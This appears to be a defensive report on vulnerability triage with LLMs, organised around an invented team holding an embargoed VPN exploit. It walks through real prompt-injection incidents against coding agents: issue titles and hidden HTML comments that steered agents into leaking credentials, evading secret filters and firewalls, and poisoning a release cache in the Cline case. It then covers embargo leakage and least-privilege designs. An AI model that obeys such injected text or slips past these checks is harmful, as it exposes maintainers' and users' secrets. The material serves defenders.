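| Novee Security's findings, three coding agents (August 2026) | Anyone with a GitHub account | Secrets in the vendors' own workflows | GitHub and API credentials | For Claude Code, a website approved in advance | Anthropic and Google issued patches, while Codex users had to change their workflows |

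EchoLeak's public identifier is its CVE number, CVE-2025-32711. When an employee asked Copilot an unrelated question, Copilot could retrieve the attacker's email as background and follow the instructions in it, even if the employee had never opened the email. An assistant connected to the invented team's inbox could take in a hostile message the same way, even if no analyst had asked it to assess that message.

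In RoguePilot, a flaw that Orca Security found, the attacker's text reached Copilot through the description of a GitHub issue. When a developer opens a Codespace (a ready-made development environment in the cloud) from an issue, Copilot immediately receives the description as a prompt. GitHub had confined Copilot to the project's own files, but the restriction did not account for links, and the attacker's pull request contained a link to a file of secrets outside the project. The editor then leaked the token from that file when it fetched a web address that Copilot had written into another file. The token gave write as well as read access, so the attacker could take over the repository. GitHub patched the flaw after Orca reported it, according to SecurityWeek.

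*Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026) describes attacks on three agents that sent stolen credentials out through GitHub itself, without an outside server. Two of the attacks were developed with researchers at Johns Hopkins University. Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review inspects proposed changes for vulnerabilities, so its job resembles triage. Instructions in a pull request's title alone made it run commands, and it published the credentials it found as a "security finding" in its review. Google's Gemini CLI Action posted its own API key in a public comment after reading text that imitated a trusted section of its prompt.

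GitHub's Copilot Agent was better protected. The attack required a developer to assign the issue to Copilot, and the attacker hid the instructions in an HTML comment so that the developer saw only a harmless request. GitHub had also added a filter that withheld secrets from commands, a scanner for tokens in outgoing code and a network firewall. The filter covered only one of the programs on the machine, the scanner missed tokens that the agent had encoded, and the firewall had to allow traffic to GitHub, where the agent sent the data. Guan obtained four credentials this way.

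Not every project that used these agents was exposed, because GitHub by default withholds secrets from workflows started by a pull request from an outsider's copy of a repository. Some projects override this default.

The fixes left most of the agents' access in place. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, Google added warnings to the system prompt but did not change the agent's tools. Anthropic blocked only the command that had listed the secrets. Guan points out that another command gives the same result, and recommends allowing only the tools the job requires. A security reviewer that reads code and writes comments may not need to run commands.

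GitLost repeated the 2025 connector attack against a newer product. GitHub Agentic Workflows, available since February 2026, lets developers describe an automated job in plain language and have an AI agent carry it out. The vulnerable workflow started when an issue was assigned, according to InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026). The agent read the issue, opened a private repository and pasted the contents into a public comment. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reports that a single issue was enough. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* describes the attack text as "politely worded", and injection classifiers tend to miss such text.

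An operator can guard against GitLost by giving the workflow access to only the one public repository whose issues it answers, so that the agent has no private code to paste. Noma Labs, which found GitLost, maintains that no change to the code can fix it, which is plausible if it means that nobody can stop the model from ever following such text.

Novee Security's work makes it harder to blame careless customers, because Elad Meged of Novee stole secrets from the vendors' own repositories under their default configurations (Witts, 2026, *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*). *Claude Code & Gemini CLI Prompt-Injection Attack* (Security Arsenal, 2026) reports that an account with no privileges could, by opening an issue, run code on the machines behind Anthropic's and Google's repositories or take over the agent's next scheduled run at OpenAI.

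Some of these failures came mainly from weaknesses in the tools rather than from persuading a model. PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD* describes a settings file that could make Gemini CLI run commands before its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, had started. Claude Code leaked the data through an address at Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, which it could visit without asking permission. A list of approved websites therefore gives little protection if an attacker can receive data through one of them.

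### The attack on Cline

The clearest case of real exploitation involves Cline, an open-source programming assistant. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a Claude-based agent to triage incoming issues. The agent could run commands, and anyone with a GitHub account could start it by opening an issue.

The agent appeared to have modest access because its GitHub token could read the repository and write to issues but could not change code. In *Clinejection*, Adnan Khan found that an attacker who controlled the agent could still place altered components in a cache, which GitHub workflows can share to avoid downloading the same components on every run. The nightly release workflow would later load and run the altered components. That workflow held the credentials for publishing the nightly test version of Cline, and the same credentials could also publish the version that ordinary users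 install.

Khan tested the first step on a copy of the repository, where Claude Opus 4.5 ran the planted command in every attempt. He reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026 and sent several follow-ups, but got no substantive reply. He published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the triage workflow within half an hour, according to the project's own account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026).

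Cline then began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry from which users install its command-line program, and left the exposed one active. The management page showed no active tokens, so the team believed it had finished. On 10 February, an anonymous correspondent told Khan that they had valid Cline credentials. Khan passed this on to Cline, which replied that it had revoked everything and that users needed to do nothing.

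On 17 February, someone used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line program. The only changes from the previous version were a new version number and an instruction to install OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent that users had not asked for. Cline withdrew the version and revoked the right token about eight hours later. Cline had told Khan that its release process required a maintainer's approval, but anyone with a token could bypass that approval by publishing directly to the registry.

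The harm was limited. Rizwan reports that the attacker delivered no malicious code and that the more widely used editor extensions were unaffected. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Henrik Plate of the security firm Endor Labs also judged the impact low despite the many downloads. But the attacker could have used the same token to publish a version that stole users' passwords.

Cline's account confirms that the token was misused, but how the attacker obtained it is less certain. Khan found signs that someone had tampered with the cache between 31 January and 3 February. He considers the triage agent the most obvious way in but could not prove it, and SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed the method. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* states more definitely that the attacker found Khan's test in public before Khan published his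 post, and used it against the triage agent. This fits the known dates, but the evidence that the triage agent was hijacked is good though circumstantial, whereas the evidence of a stolen credential is firm.

Rizwan concludes that the agent's set-up was "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access" (the ability to run commands on the machine). Cline has since dropped AI triage and says any replacement will be read-only and unable to run commands. It has also stopped using long-lived npm tokens and now tests whether a revoked credential still works instead of relying on a management page.

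It is hard to tell how many similar attacks have gone unnoticed. Lyons (2026) notes in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* that after a Comment and Control attack, the attacker could change the pull request's title back to an innocent one and delete the agent's comment. The lack of known victims is therefore only weak evidence that nobody used the technique.

### Bounties without advisories

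Anthropic, Google and GitHub all confirmed the Comment and Control flaws. Anthropic paid a bounty of $100, Google $1,337 and GitHub $500. Anthropic also raised its severity rating for the flaw from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10. HackerOne had paid $2,500 for the flaw in Hai, although that flaw could change only the assistant's recommendations.

None of the three companies assigned a CVE number or published an advisory. Software projects often pin a tool to a fixed version so that updates do not break anything, and Lyons quotes Guan as knowing "for sure" that some users had pinned a vulnerable one. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* explains that vulnerability scanners will not flag a flaw without a CVE number. CISA also adds only flaws with a CVE number to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities. A team could therefore scan its systems every night and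 still not learn that its triage agent is an old version that leaks its keys.

The companies did not answer Lyons's questions for The Register, but they did reply to the researchers. Anthropic said the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". In its documentation, Anthropic tells users to run the tool only on trusted pull requests and recommends that a maintainer approve every outside contributor's workflow first. GitHub at first closed the report as a known issue without significant risk. After Guan showed that the agent's filter was supposed to prevent the leak, GitHub reopened it, called the problem a known "architectural limitation" and said it was looking for ways to restrict the exposure.

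This defence has some merit. A CVE normally describes a flaw that a particular version fixes, while prompt injection exploits how models work and will remain possible after any patch. The Next Web acknowledges that no established framework exists for disclosing such flaws.

But Anthropic did change its software, and it could have published an advisory telling users of older versions that they lacked the new protection. A warning in the documentation mainly reaches people installing the tool, and Anthropic updated it only after Guan's report. Microsoft's EchoLeak flaw received a CVE number in 2025, so the CVE system can evidently cover prompt injection.

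Practice may be improving. Anthropic assigned CVE-2026-54316 to the flaw that Novee found in Claude Code after several patches, according to eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026*. The flaw in Gemini CLI is CVE-2026-12537, and ThreatCluster's *Vulnerabilities in AI Coding Tools Expose GitHub Secrets to Attackers* (2026) gives its severity as 10.0, the maximum. Both are specific software faults that can be tied to version numbers. Problems caused mostly by an agent's configuration, such as GitLost, are harder to record as CVEs, and GitHub had not documented GitLost when the news broke. The invented team should therefore read the release notes and security documentation of every agent it runs, rather than rely on its scanner alone.

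### Running what a stranger sends

Reproducing a flaw is dangerous even if the model has understood the report correctly and nobody has tricked it. Testing the VPN exploit means running code or following steps from a stranger, and a genuine exploit can also copy the tester's passwords. Security engineers faced this risk long before language models, but an automated pipeline may run every submission, including those an engineer would have rejected after one page. Programs that require a working proof of concept, as GitHub's now does, also give their reviewers more untrusted code.

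An agent that reads a short, harmless-looking script before approving it may still run code it has not read. A proof of concept often needs other software, and the command that installs this software may download and run a program that appears nowhere in the report. In Khan's test, the installation command ran the attacker's code before the model could inspect it.

Sometimes an attack only requires someone to open the files. Hackers planted malware in Microsoft's own repositories that stole credentials when someone opened the code in tools such as Claude Code or Gemini CLI, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Hacked to Deliver Malware to Claude and Gemini Users*. Microsoft shut down more than 70 repositories in response. This attack did not target a triage system, but checking the sender's reputation would not have stopped it, because the repositories belonged to a well-known company. A sandbox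 also offers no protection against a file that takes effect before the sandbox starts, as the Gemini CLI flaw shows.

Written steps can be harmful without any attached code. The report may refer the tester to a setup guide on an outside website. Willison (2025), in *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, describes a demonstration in which instructions in tiny type in such a guide made Google's Antigravity programming tool collect credentials and send them out through its browser. The steps may also name the wrong target. If page 7 of the VPN report labels a hospital's network address a "public test gateway", an agent that follows the steps will attack the hospital from a government network.

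The stranger's code also produces the output used to judge the test. A script can print that it has full control of the gateway without having touched it. Its output can also include instructions, which the model will read when it checks whether the test succeeded. The team should verify the result independently of the script, for example by checking whether a harmless marker file has appeared on the test gateway.

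A sandbox without real credentials greatly limits this danger, and designing one is part of separating privileges. At a minimum, the machine that runs the exploit should not hold the agent's keys. Cline's setup broke this rule because its triage agent could run a stranger's installation command on a machine that held an API key and shared a cache with the release workflow.

### What the VPN report could reach

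Suppose the invented team wants to save its analysts time and connects one agent to its mailbox, ticket system and code repository. The agent reads the PDF with all three connections open. A hidden instruction on page 11, or a polite request in the main text, could then reach the following:

| Connection | What the agent could read | What it could send or change |
|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | Other embargoed reports, correspondence with vendors and password-reset messages | Mail to vendors or hospitals in the team's name, and deleted or forwarded messages |
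| Ticket system | Analysts' notes and the register of organisations that run the gateway | The severity, deadline and status of any case, and comments visible to outside partners |
| Repository | Draft advisories, scoring rules and any secrets stored with the code | The pipeline's code, its rules and the detection files that hospitals download |

The connections are more dangerous together than separately. The ticket system lists the hospitals that have not yet protected their gateways, and the mailbox contains proofs of concept for other unpatched flaws. The ticket system cannot email outsiders, but the agent can email them its contents. If the agent included both the list and the proofs of concept in a reply to the sender, it would give an attacker a set of targets and the means to attack them.

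Through the mailbox, an attacker can also get into accounts that the team never connected to the agent and that would not appear in a list of its tools. Many services let users reset a password through an emailed link. If the team's account at a vendor's private support portal works this way, an attacker can request a reset, get the agent to forward the email, and use the link to log in.

Removing the agent's permission to change code would help, but the team would still have to check which inputs its other automated jobs use without verification. Suppose the agent can only read the repository, but it runs exploits on a machine that shares a cache with the nightly job that builds the detection files. The researcher's proof of concept could alter a component in that cache on Monday afternoon. That night, the job would build the files with the altered component, sign them with the team's key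 and publish them. Hospitals that install updates automatically would have them by Tuesday morning.

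## Keeping embargoed and restricted documents confidential

The VPN report can also leak without a hidden instruction or a hijacked tool. Each step of the pipeline saves text for the next step or for engineers who may need to trace a fault. The copies differ in who can read them and how long they are kept, and a leak of any one of them would break the embargo.

### Counting the copies

Suppose the invented team uses an outside company's LLM and has left most settings as it found them. The lifetimes below are invented, but plausible for such a system:

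| Copy | Who can read it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Original PDF | Analysts and mail administrators | Until someone deletes the case |
| Extracted text | Pipeline engineers | 30 days |
| Search index | Anyone whose question retrieves a passage | Until someone rebuilds the index |
| Team's prompt log | Pipeline engineers and the company that hosts the logs | 180 days |
| Provider's retained log | Authorised staff at the LLM provider | 30 days, or longer if a filter flags the request |
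| Summary | All duty officers | As long as the case |
| Ticket | Analysts, outside partners and everyone who gets its email notifications | Indefinitely |

The real number of copies is higher than seven because the pipeline splits the analysis into small tasks, and each call to the model usually sends the report's text again. With five calls, the team's log and the provider's log hold five copies each, bringing the total to 15. If the team reruns the analysis after finding the hidden text on page 11, the rerun adds at least ten more.

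If the vendor needs 60 days to prepare a fix, the team's prompt log will still contain the exploit four months after the fix comes out. This may matter even after the embargo ends, because many hospitals will not have installed the fix yet. The researcher may also expect the report to stay confidential after the embargo. The Linux kernel's *Security bugs*, which explains how to report kernel flaws, commits the kernel team to keeping the original report and the discussion about it confidential permanently. The team publishes exploits and the reporter's identity only with the reporter's permission.

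Copying even a few words from a confidential document can do a lot of damage. An attacker who sees a ticket titled "Takeover without login in VPN gateway" knows where to look, and the ticket system may email that title to thirty people.

### Does an LLM service endanger an embargo?

On 28 April 2026, Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for large open-source projects, started a thread on oss-security, a public mailing list for open-source security. Maintainers on his projects were using LLMs to write fixes and advisories, and he believed that public LLM services add users' prompts to their training data. He asked whether this endangered embargoes and whether shorter embargoes would help.

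His question combines the claim that an LLM service leaks what a user tells it with the claim that somebody else, asking a similar model about the same code, finds the flaw independently. These claims need different evidence. A strict contract with the provider might prevent a leak, but it would not prevent independent rediscovery.

The evidence for leaks through training is weak. Greg Dahlman replied that the mailing lists already limit embargoes to 14 days, far less time than a provider needs to train a new model. He thought even a 90-day embargo was probably too short for training to be the main concern, and doubted that providers reuse one customer's stored data for another. Stanley later passed on an estimate from colleagues that new data takes about six months to reach a public model. At that rate, a report submitted on the first day of a 90-day embargo would reach the model about three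 months after the embargo ended. But the estimate is secondhand, and Stanley did not trust the delay to be the same for every service or to stay that long. Neither of them cited a case of an embargoed flaw leaking through training.

The delay does not protect against other leaks from a provider, since someone who steals its logs can read the VPN report the same day. Dahlman worried more about the tools around the model and quoted a statement from the support forum of Cursor, a programming tool, that its agent could read files without asking for confirmation. He also advised assuming that anyone who receives a document might leak it, and said he never puts clients' data on shared services.

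The embargo breaches Stanley described happened because his projects were trying to handle so many reports in private that accidents exposed flaws before the fixes were ready.

The evidence for rediscovery is better. Lang (2026), who works on cryptography at Red Hat, reported that several independent groups using LLMs had found the same flaws during the embargo period. Greg Kroah-Hartman saw duplicate reports of kernel bugs arrive within the few days it took to merge a fix. Douglas Bagnall of Samba, a file-sharing project, estimated that the project gets duplicate reports for maybe a third of its valid security bugs. The invalid reports all seemed to be wrong in different ways, so the duplicates don't look like one model's mistake reported several times.

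Duplicate reports that arrive within days of the first come too soon for a model to have been trained on it, so independent discovery is the most likely explanation. However, the evidence for these duplicates is maintainers' impressions, and only Bagnall gave a figure. We also can't tell from them how often attackers find the same bugs, because an attacker who finds one has no reason to report it.

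### How much secrecy is still worth the trouble

Jacob Bachmeyer concluded in the thread that maintainers should treat any flaw found with an LLM as already public. Willy Tarreau, a kernel developer, agreed and said that embargoes now "play against security", because users stay exposed to anyone who finds the same problem. He had begun publishing fixes quickly and leaving unnecessary details out of the accompanying notes. Bachmeyer later added that private handling has its own drawbacks and can delay the patch. He argued that it brings the project little benefit if an attacker can find the flaw with the same tool.

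Dahlman objected that how easily others can repeat a discovery depends on how it was made. Anyone can run a small model on a desktop computer, but few people can spend tens of thousands of dollars on computing to find a bug. He also argued that dropping an embargo doesn't reduce the work and interrupts maintainers more often, so they fix fewer bugs. Tarreau thought the model's strength mattered little, since a determined researcher could run a small model several times.

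Bagnall pointed out that LLMs also make it easier to build an exploit from a patch or an announcement. A project that publishes early may therefore give attackers a head start over users who install updates slowly. He saw this as a reason to coordinate the release of fixes, even if the flaw is no longer much of a secret.

Stanley decided to keep reminding colleagues to avoid unnecessary embargoes and to be careful with public LLM services when working on embargoed flaws. He noted that many maintainers relied on LLMs so heavily that they resisted being told not to use them for this work.

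The kernel project went further in May 2026, when it told anyone who found a bug with AI assistance to "treat it as public". Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use* dates the rule to Linux 7.1, and Tarreau, in *Documentation*, credits it to Linus Torvalds and Kroah-Hartman. The Linux kernel document justifies the rule by the security team's experience that several researchers find such bugs at once, often on the same day. But the reporter must not publish the reproducer, the code that triggers the bug, and should only mention that it exists so that maintainers can ask for it privately.

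The rule affects how soon a fix comes out. The kernel team releases fixes for publicly known bugs immediately. For other bugs, it allows a delay of up to seven days after a robust fix exists, or 14 in exceptional cases. Alan Coopersmith of Oracle says that maintainers of the DNS servers BIND, Unbound and PowerDNS seem to be moving in the same direction.

The hypothetical team should be cautious about copying the kernel rule. Anyone can give the kernel's source code to a model, but the VPN gateway is closed-source, so its flaw is probably harder to rediscover, although attackers can still analyse the installed software. The kernel's developers can also fix their own bugs, while the team has to wait for the vendor. If the team published the flaw at once, hospitals would learn about it before a fix was available.

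The team can still ask the researcher how they found the flaw. If it took them an hour with a public model, the team should press the vendor for an early disclosure date and tell operators how to shield the gateway in the meantime. The team has no reason to be less careful with the exploit, because an attacker who rediscovers the flaw still has to write one.

### Restricted files in a public chatbot

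In the best-known reported lapse of this kind, Madhu Gottumukkala, then acting director of CISA, put sensitive contracting documents into the public version of ChatGPT in the summer of 2025, Politico reported on 27 January 2026. Four officials at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent department, said the uploads set off internal security alerts and led DHS to review whether they had exposed government information, according to TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT*.

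The documents that CISA's acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, uploaded to ChatGPT were not classified. Pandagle (2026), in *CISA Acting Director's ChatGPT Uploads Again Draw Internal Anonymous Claims*, describes them as restricted files marked for office use and reports that DHS confirmed he had temporary permission to use ChatGPT. A CISA spokesperson said he last used it in mid-July 2025 under an exception granted to some employees, and that the agency otherwise blocks it by default. IBTimes UK's *Cyber Chief Madhu Gottumukkala Caught in ChatGPT Scandal* treats this as disproving DHS officials' timeline, but the agency's own statement is not enough to disprove it.

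CISA has confirmed that Gottumukkala used the service, but the account of what he uploaded comes from unnamed officials. No outsider is known to have obtained the files. Senator Grassley (2026), who chairs the Judiciary Committee, wrote to Gottumukkala on 5 February to ask whether the reports were accurate, which documents he had uploaded, and whether anyone had asked OpenAI to remove them.

That last question would be hard to answer for the hypothetical team's analyst who pastes the VPN report into a chatbot. An alert can reveal the mistake within minutes, but by then the provider has the text. The team would depend on that provider, with which it may have no contract beyond the standard consumer terms.

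Blocking unapproved services is therefore sensible, but any exception that allows a chatbot should specify the kinds of documents it covers and the date it ends. The team also needs an approved service that works well enough for urgent tasks. Stanley's experience suggests that people who depend on these tools will otherwise look for a way around the block.

The kernel document applies a similar standard to much simpler tools. It discourages reports in formats such as Markdown partly because readers may open them in an online viewer, which it calls unacceptable for a confidential report.

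### What the provider keeps

Czarniak advises organisations to enforce zero-data-retention agreements with LLM providers, so that the providers never train models on discovered vulnerabilities. Such an agreement commits the provider to discard prompts and answers once it has processed them. A promise not to train on customers' data is weaker, because the provider could still store the VPN report for a month, during which an employee or intruder could read it or a court could order its release. Stanley's colleagues mentioned business contracts that rule out learning from prompts or sharing knowledge between customers. He remarked that whether to believe such promises, or to trust the provider to carry them out correctly, is a separate question.

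Zero-retention agreements usually have exceptions, and the team has to read the contract to find them. A provider may keep requests that its misuse filters flag, or preserve records when the law requires it. Features that store files or continue earlier conversations must save some data. Plug-ins may send text to other companies that have not signed the agreement.

The exception for misuse is especially awkward in this field. Czarniak notes that many providers block or throttle offensive security work by default. A proof of concept for taking over a VPN gateway is an attack and looks like one, so the pages that the provider keeps and shows to a human reviewer may be the most dangerous in the report. The team should ask in advance how the provider treats flagged requests from approved security customers. It can also leave the exploit out of tasks that do not need it, such as finding the vendor's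 contact details or checking whether the report is a duplicate.

Running a model on the team's own machines avoids leaving copies with a provider, but other copies remain. A local system can keep a full prompt log for years, and it may still send text outside if an engineer connects it to a web search or a hosted monitoring service. The team also becomes responsible for patching and securing a server that processes every embargoed report.

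### Searching with the user's permissions

The search index can also expose a document to colleagues who could not open the original. Suppose a trainee at the example team, who has no access to the VPN case, asks the assistant what is new in remote access. The index contains the VPN report because the indexing program had permission to read every case. If the search checks only that the trainee may use the assistant, the model receives passages from the report and summarises the embargoed flaw for the trainee.

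Permission-aware retrieval prevents this by searching with the permissions of the person who asked. When the pipeline splits the report into passages, it stores the case number and the list of permitted readers with each one. The search gets the trainee's identity from the login system and covers only passages the trainee may read. Before passing a result to the model, the software checks the original document's current permissions, because the list stored in the index may still include an analyst who left the case yesterday.

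This check has to happen before the text reaches the model. Instructing the model to withhold certain passages from the trainee would leave those passages in its context and rely on it to follow the instruction. Saved answers can also bypass the check. If the assistant stores its reply to an authorised analyst and reuses it when the trainee asks the same question, the trainee gets the summary without any search. Fine-tuning on past cases has the same weakness, because the software cannot filter what a model has learned according to who is asking.

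Permission checks, which keep unauthorized people from reading documents, would not have stopped EchoLeak, because Copilot acted with the rights of an employee who was allowed to read the stolen files.

### Markings that stay with the text

A summary of a secret document is usually secret too, but it may look like a new document with no restrictions. The pipeline should give every summary, ticket and index entry the strictest marking of any of its sources. Ordinary software can copy the marking, so it doesn't depend on the model's output. A person can lower the marking later, for instance after removing the product's name and the steps of the attack.

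Incident-response teams often use the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), maintained by FIRST, for this purpose. The sender chooses a colour, and a recipient who wants to share more widely must ask the sender first. The colours describe people and organisations, so a team has to decide whether an LLM provider counts as a recipient. The last column gives one cautious answer:

| Marking | Who may receive the information | Possible rule for the pipeline |
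|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individual recipients | No outside service and no shared index |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | Local model, with an index limited to the case |
| TLP:AMBER | The organisation and its clients, if they need to know | Approved zero-retention service, with an index limited to the case |
| TLP:GREEN | The wider security community, but not the public | Any approved service |
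| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | Any service |

Under these rules, the team would have a person or an isolated local model process a VPN report marked TLP:RED, or ask the researcher for permission to use the team's contracted service. Reports from strangers often arrive unmarked, and the safest default is to treat them as restricted until the team has spoken to the sender.

Some teams also use the Permissible Actions Protocol (PAP), which limits what recipients may do with information. At its strictest level, recipients may take only actions that outsiders cannot detect, which would rule out looking up an attacker's web address through an online service. An assistant with web search could break that rule while answering a question, so the software should turn search off when the assistant handles information marked at that level.

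### Harmless fragments that add up

Permissions and markings usually apply to one document at a time, but a model can combine many. Suppose a register open to all staff lists 600 organisations, and a calendar entry shows an urgent call with the gateway vendor's security engineers. Other documents narrow the possibilities:

| Fact from an ordinary document | Organisations that still fit |
|---|---|
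| The organisation is in the register | 600 |
| It bought this vendor's gateway | 60 |
| It is a hospital | 12 |
| It is in the northern region | 3 |
| It has booked emergency network maintenance for Saturday | 1 |

None of these facts is secret, but together they suggest that a particular hospital's gateway has a dangerous vulnerability that will stay unpatched until Saturday. An employee could have worked this out by hand, but it would have taken an afternoon and a reason to suspect it. An assistant can do it in seconds when someone asks which hospitals have urgent problems this week.

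The usual controls miss this. The permission check passes because the employee is allowed to read every document involved. If all the documents are TLP:GREEN, the answer inherits TLP:GREEN, even though the team would restrict a written list of vulnerable hospitals more tightly.

The team can reduce the danger by marking calendar entries, travel bookings and draft notices the same way as the embargoed case that led to them. In this example, that would hide the call with the vendor and remove the reason to suspect the gateway. The team can also limit each search to one case or one kind of document unless the user explains why a wider one is needed. A fixed rule could send an authorised analyst any answer that names both an operator and a product under embargo.

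These measures will not catch everything, because nobody can list all the sensitive combinations in advance, and a patient insider could ask for one fact a day and combine them outside the system. Broad searches are also among the best reasons to have an assistant, so strict limits will cause the team to miss some useful connections between cases.

### Deleting the copies

Deleting the original PDF leaves most of the other copies in place. The pipeline should give the original a case number and attach that number to every extraction, index entry, log record and summary, so that one command can find them all. The index needs particular attention because it usually contains readable passages, and even the lists of numbers used for searching can reveal much of the original text. Restoring a backup may bring back a deleted copy months later unless the restore program checks a record of past deletions.

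Deleting documents makes mistakes harder to investigate. If the model underrates the VPN flaw, the team will want to know exactly what text it received. The team can keep one original in restricted storage and record only the file's digital fingerprint, the version of the instructions and the time of the call in the prompt log. An investigator with access to the case can then reconstruct the request, while an engineer who opens the log to fix a fault sees no exploit. This works only if the team also keeps the version of the extraction software it used. The team should also keep any extractor or model output that it could not reproduce exactly.

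### Reports under the Cyber Resilience Act

Since 11 September 2026, European law has created another set of copies by requiring manufacturers of digital products to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. For an exploited flaw, the final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available.

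The researcher's PDF would not trigger this duty by itself. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions* of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, the duty requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw without the system owner's permission. A proof of concept shows only that someone could exploit the flaw. The researcher also cannot use the Single Reporting Platform, the website for these notifications, because it does not yet accept voluntary reports. ENISA tells voluntary reporters to contact their national team directly.

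Suppose the invented team is in the EU, the gateway's vendor has its main establishment in the same country, and a hospital's logs later show a real break-in through the flaw. Once the vendor becomes aware of the break-in, it has 24 hours to send an early warning to the team and, normally at the same time, to ENISA. The team must then pass the warning without delay to its counterparts in the other EU countries where the vendor sells the gateway, which could be as many as 26.

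The European Union's *Establishment of a single reporting platform* (2024), Article 16 of the Act, calls for strict security protocols and sharing on a need-to-know basis while a flaw has no fix. ENISA must manage the risks to the platform and tell the national teams and the Commission about any security incident affecting it. Company representatives log in with personal accounts and multi-factor authentication. However, a representative can submit up to 20 notifications before anyone has verified their link to the manufacturer. A triage model should therefore treat reports from the platform as untrusted text, even though they arrive through an official channel.

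A team may delay sharing in exceptional cases. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) allows this if the risk of passing on the information outweighs the benefit and restrictions such as TLP or PAP cannot reduce the risk enough. One of four further conditions must also apply:

- The manufacturer expects to provide a remedy within 72 hours.
- The notification contains enough detail to build an exploit.
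- The team can share a partial version that still lets the others protect themselves.
- The team learned of the flaw while acting as a trusted intermediary in a coordinated disclosure.

The invented team could rely on the last condition because the researcher contacted it first. It could then withhold the notification for as long as strictly necessary and until the parties to the disclosure agreed. These delays do not affect ENISA's access. In rarer cases, such as when the manufacturer indicates that further sharing would create an imminent high risk, ENISA at first receives only general information about the product and the exploit.

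Neither Article 16 nor the delegated regulation mentions language models, and the platform cannot control what 27 national teams do with a notification after they receive it. One team that is careless with its prompt logs could undo the other teams' precautions. The delegated regulation lets the team that first received a notification withhold it from another team if there is serious doubt that the other team can keep it confidential. Its examples are teams that have suffered a security incident or rely on outdated or vulnerable software, but a team known to paste notifications into a public chatbot would arguably qualify too.

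## Separating privileges between the stages

Markings and contracts limit who may hold the VPN report, but not what a model can do after reading it. Filters miss some hidden instructions, and the hypothetical team often cannot tell from a model's output whether the model followed one. The safest assumption is that the author of a submission controls every model that has read it. The harm the author can do then depends on what those models can read, change and send.

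Least privilege means giving each component only the data, credentials and actions its task needs. The single agent in the earlier example had access to the mailbox, the ticket system and the code repository while it read the PDF. Scoring a flaw requires none of that access, because a model can work out a CVSS vector from the extracted text and the scoring rules, and ordinary software can copy the vector into the ticket.

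The agent needs limited permissions as well as a separate login. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without establishing which actions it may take there. For example, the team's ticket system might accept any change from the agent's account, including a new deadline on an unrelated case. A narrower credential would let the agent add one draft to one case and expire when the analysis ended.

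### At most two of three properties

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a quick test of whether an agent has too much power. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- **A:** It processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** It can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three should act only with human approval or another reliable check. A new session begins when the agent restarts with an empty context.

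A triage model always reads untrusted text, so for each task the team has to choose between giving it access to sensitive data and letting it change systems or send messages. The scoring model can read the embargoed case if it can only produce a draft for an analyst. The machine that runs the exploit can change a test gateway if it holds no secrets. The service that warns hospitals can have both sensitive data and the ability to send messages if it works from an approved notice and never reads the researcher's text.

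Meta also allows an agent to switch combinations during a session, as long as it cannot switch back. For example, the team's agent could look up public information about the vendor, permanently lose its internet connection, and then open the case archive. If the agent opened the archive first, a hostile web page could get it to send out what it had read.

The rule addresses the most damaging results of prompt injection. Meta says the rule does not prevent agents' ordinary mistakes or less serious results such as misinformation in an answer. In triage, however, misinformation such as a false severity score can be very serious.

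### A model that reads and a model that plans

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from a stricter principle. Once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They doubt that general-purpose agents can meet this standard with current models, so they describe six narrower designs. All six have possible uses in triage:

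| Pattern | How it works | Possible use | What a hostile report can still affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from fixed actions and never sees their results | Turning an analyst's request into a standard database search | Nothing, because the model never reads the report |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading outside data | Reading a report and saving a draft summary | The text of the draft |
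| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Finding every report about one product | The answer about that report |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads untrusted text without tools | Summarising a report for the vendor | The summary |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a program that calls the tools and the reading model | A longer task with several conditions | The values in the program and which branch it takes |
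| Context minimisation | Software removes text from the context after the model has used it | Removing an outsider's question before the model writes up the search results | Whatever the model did before the removal |

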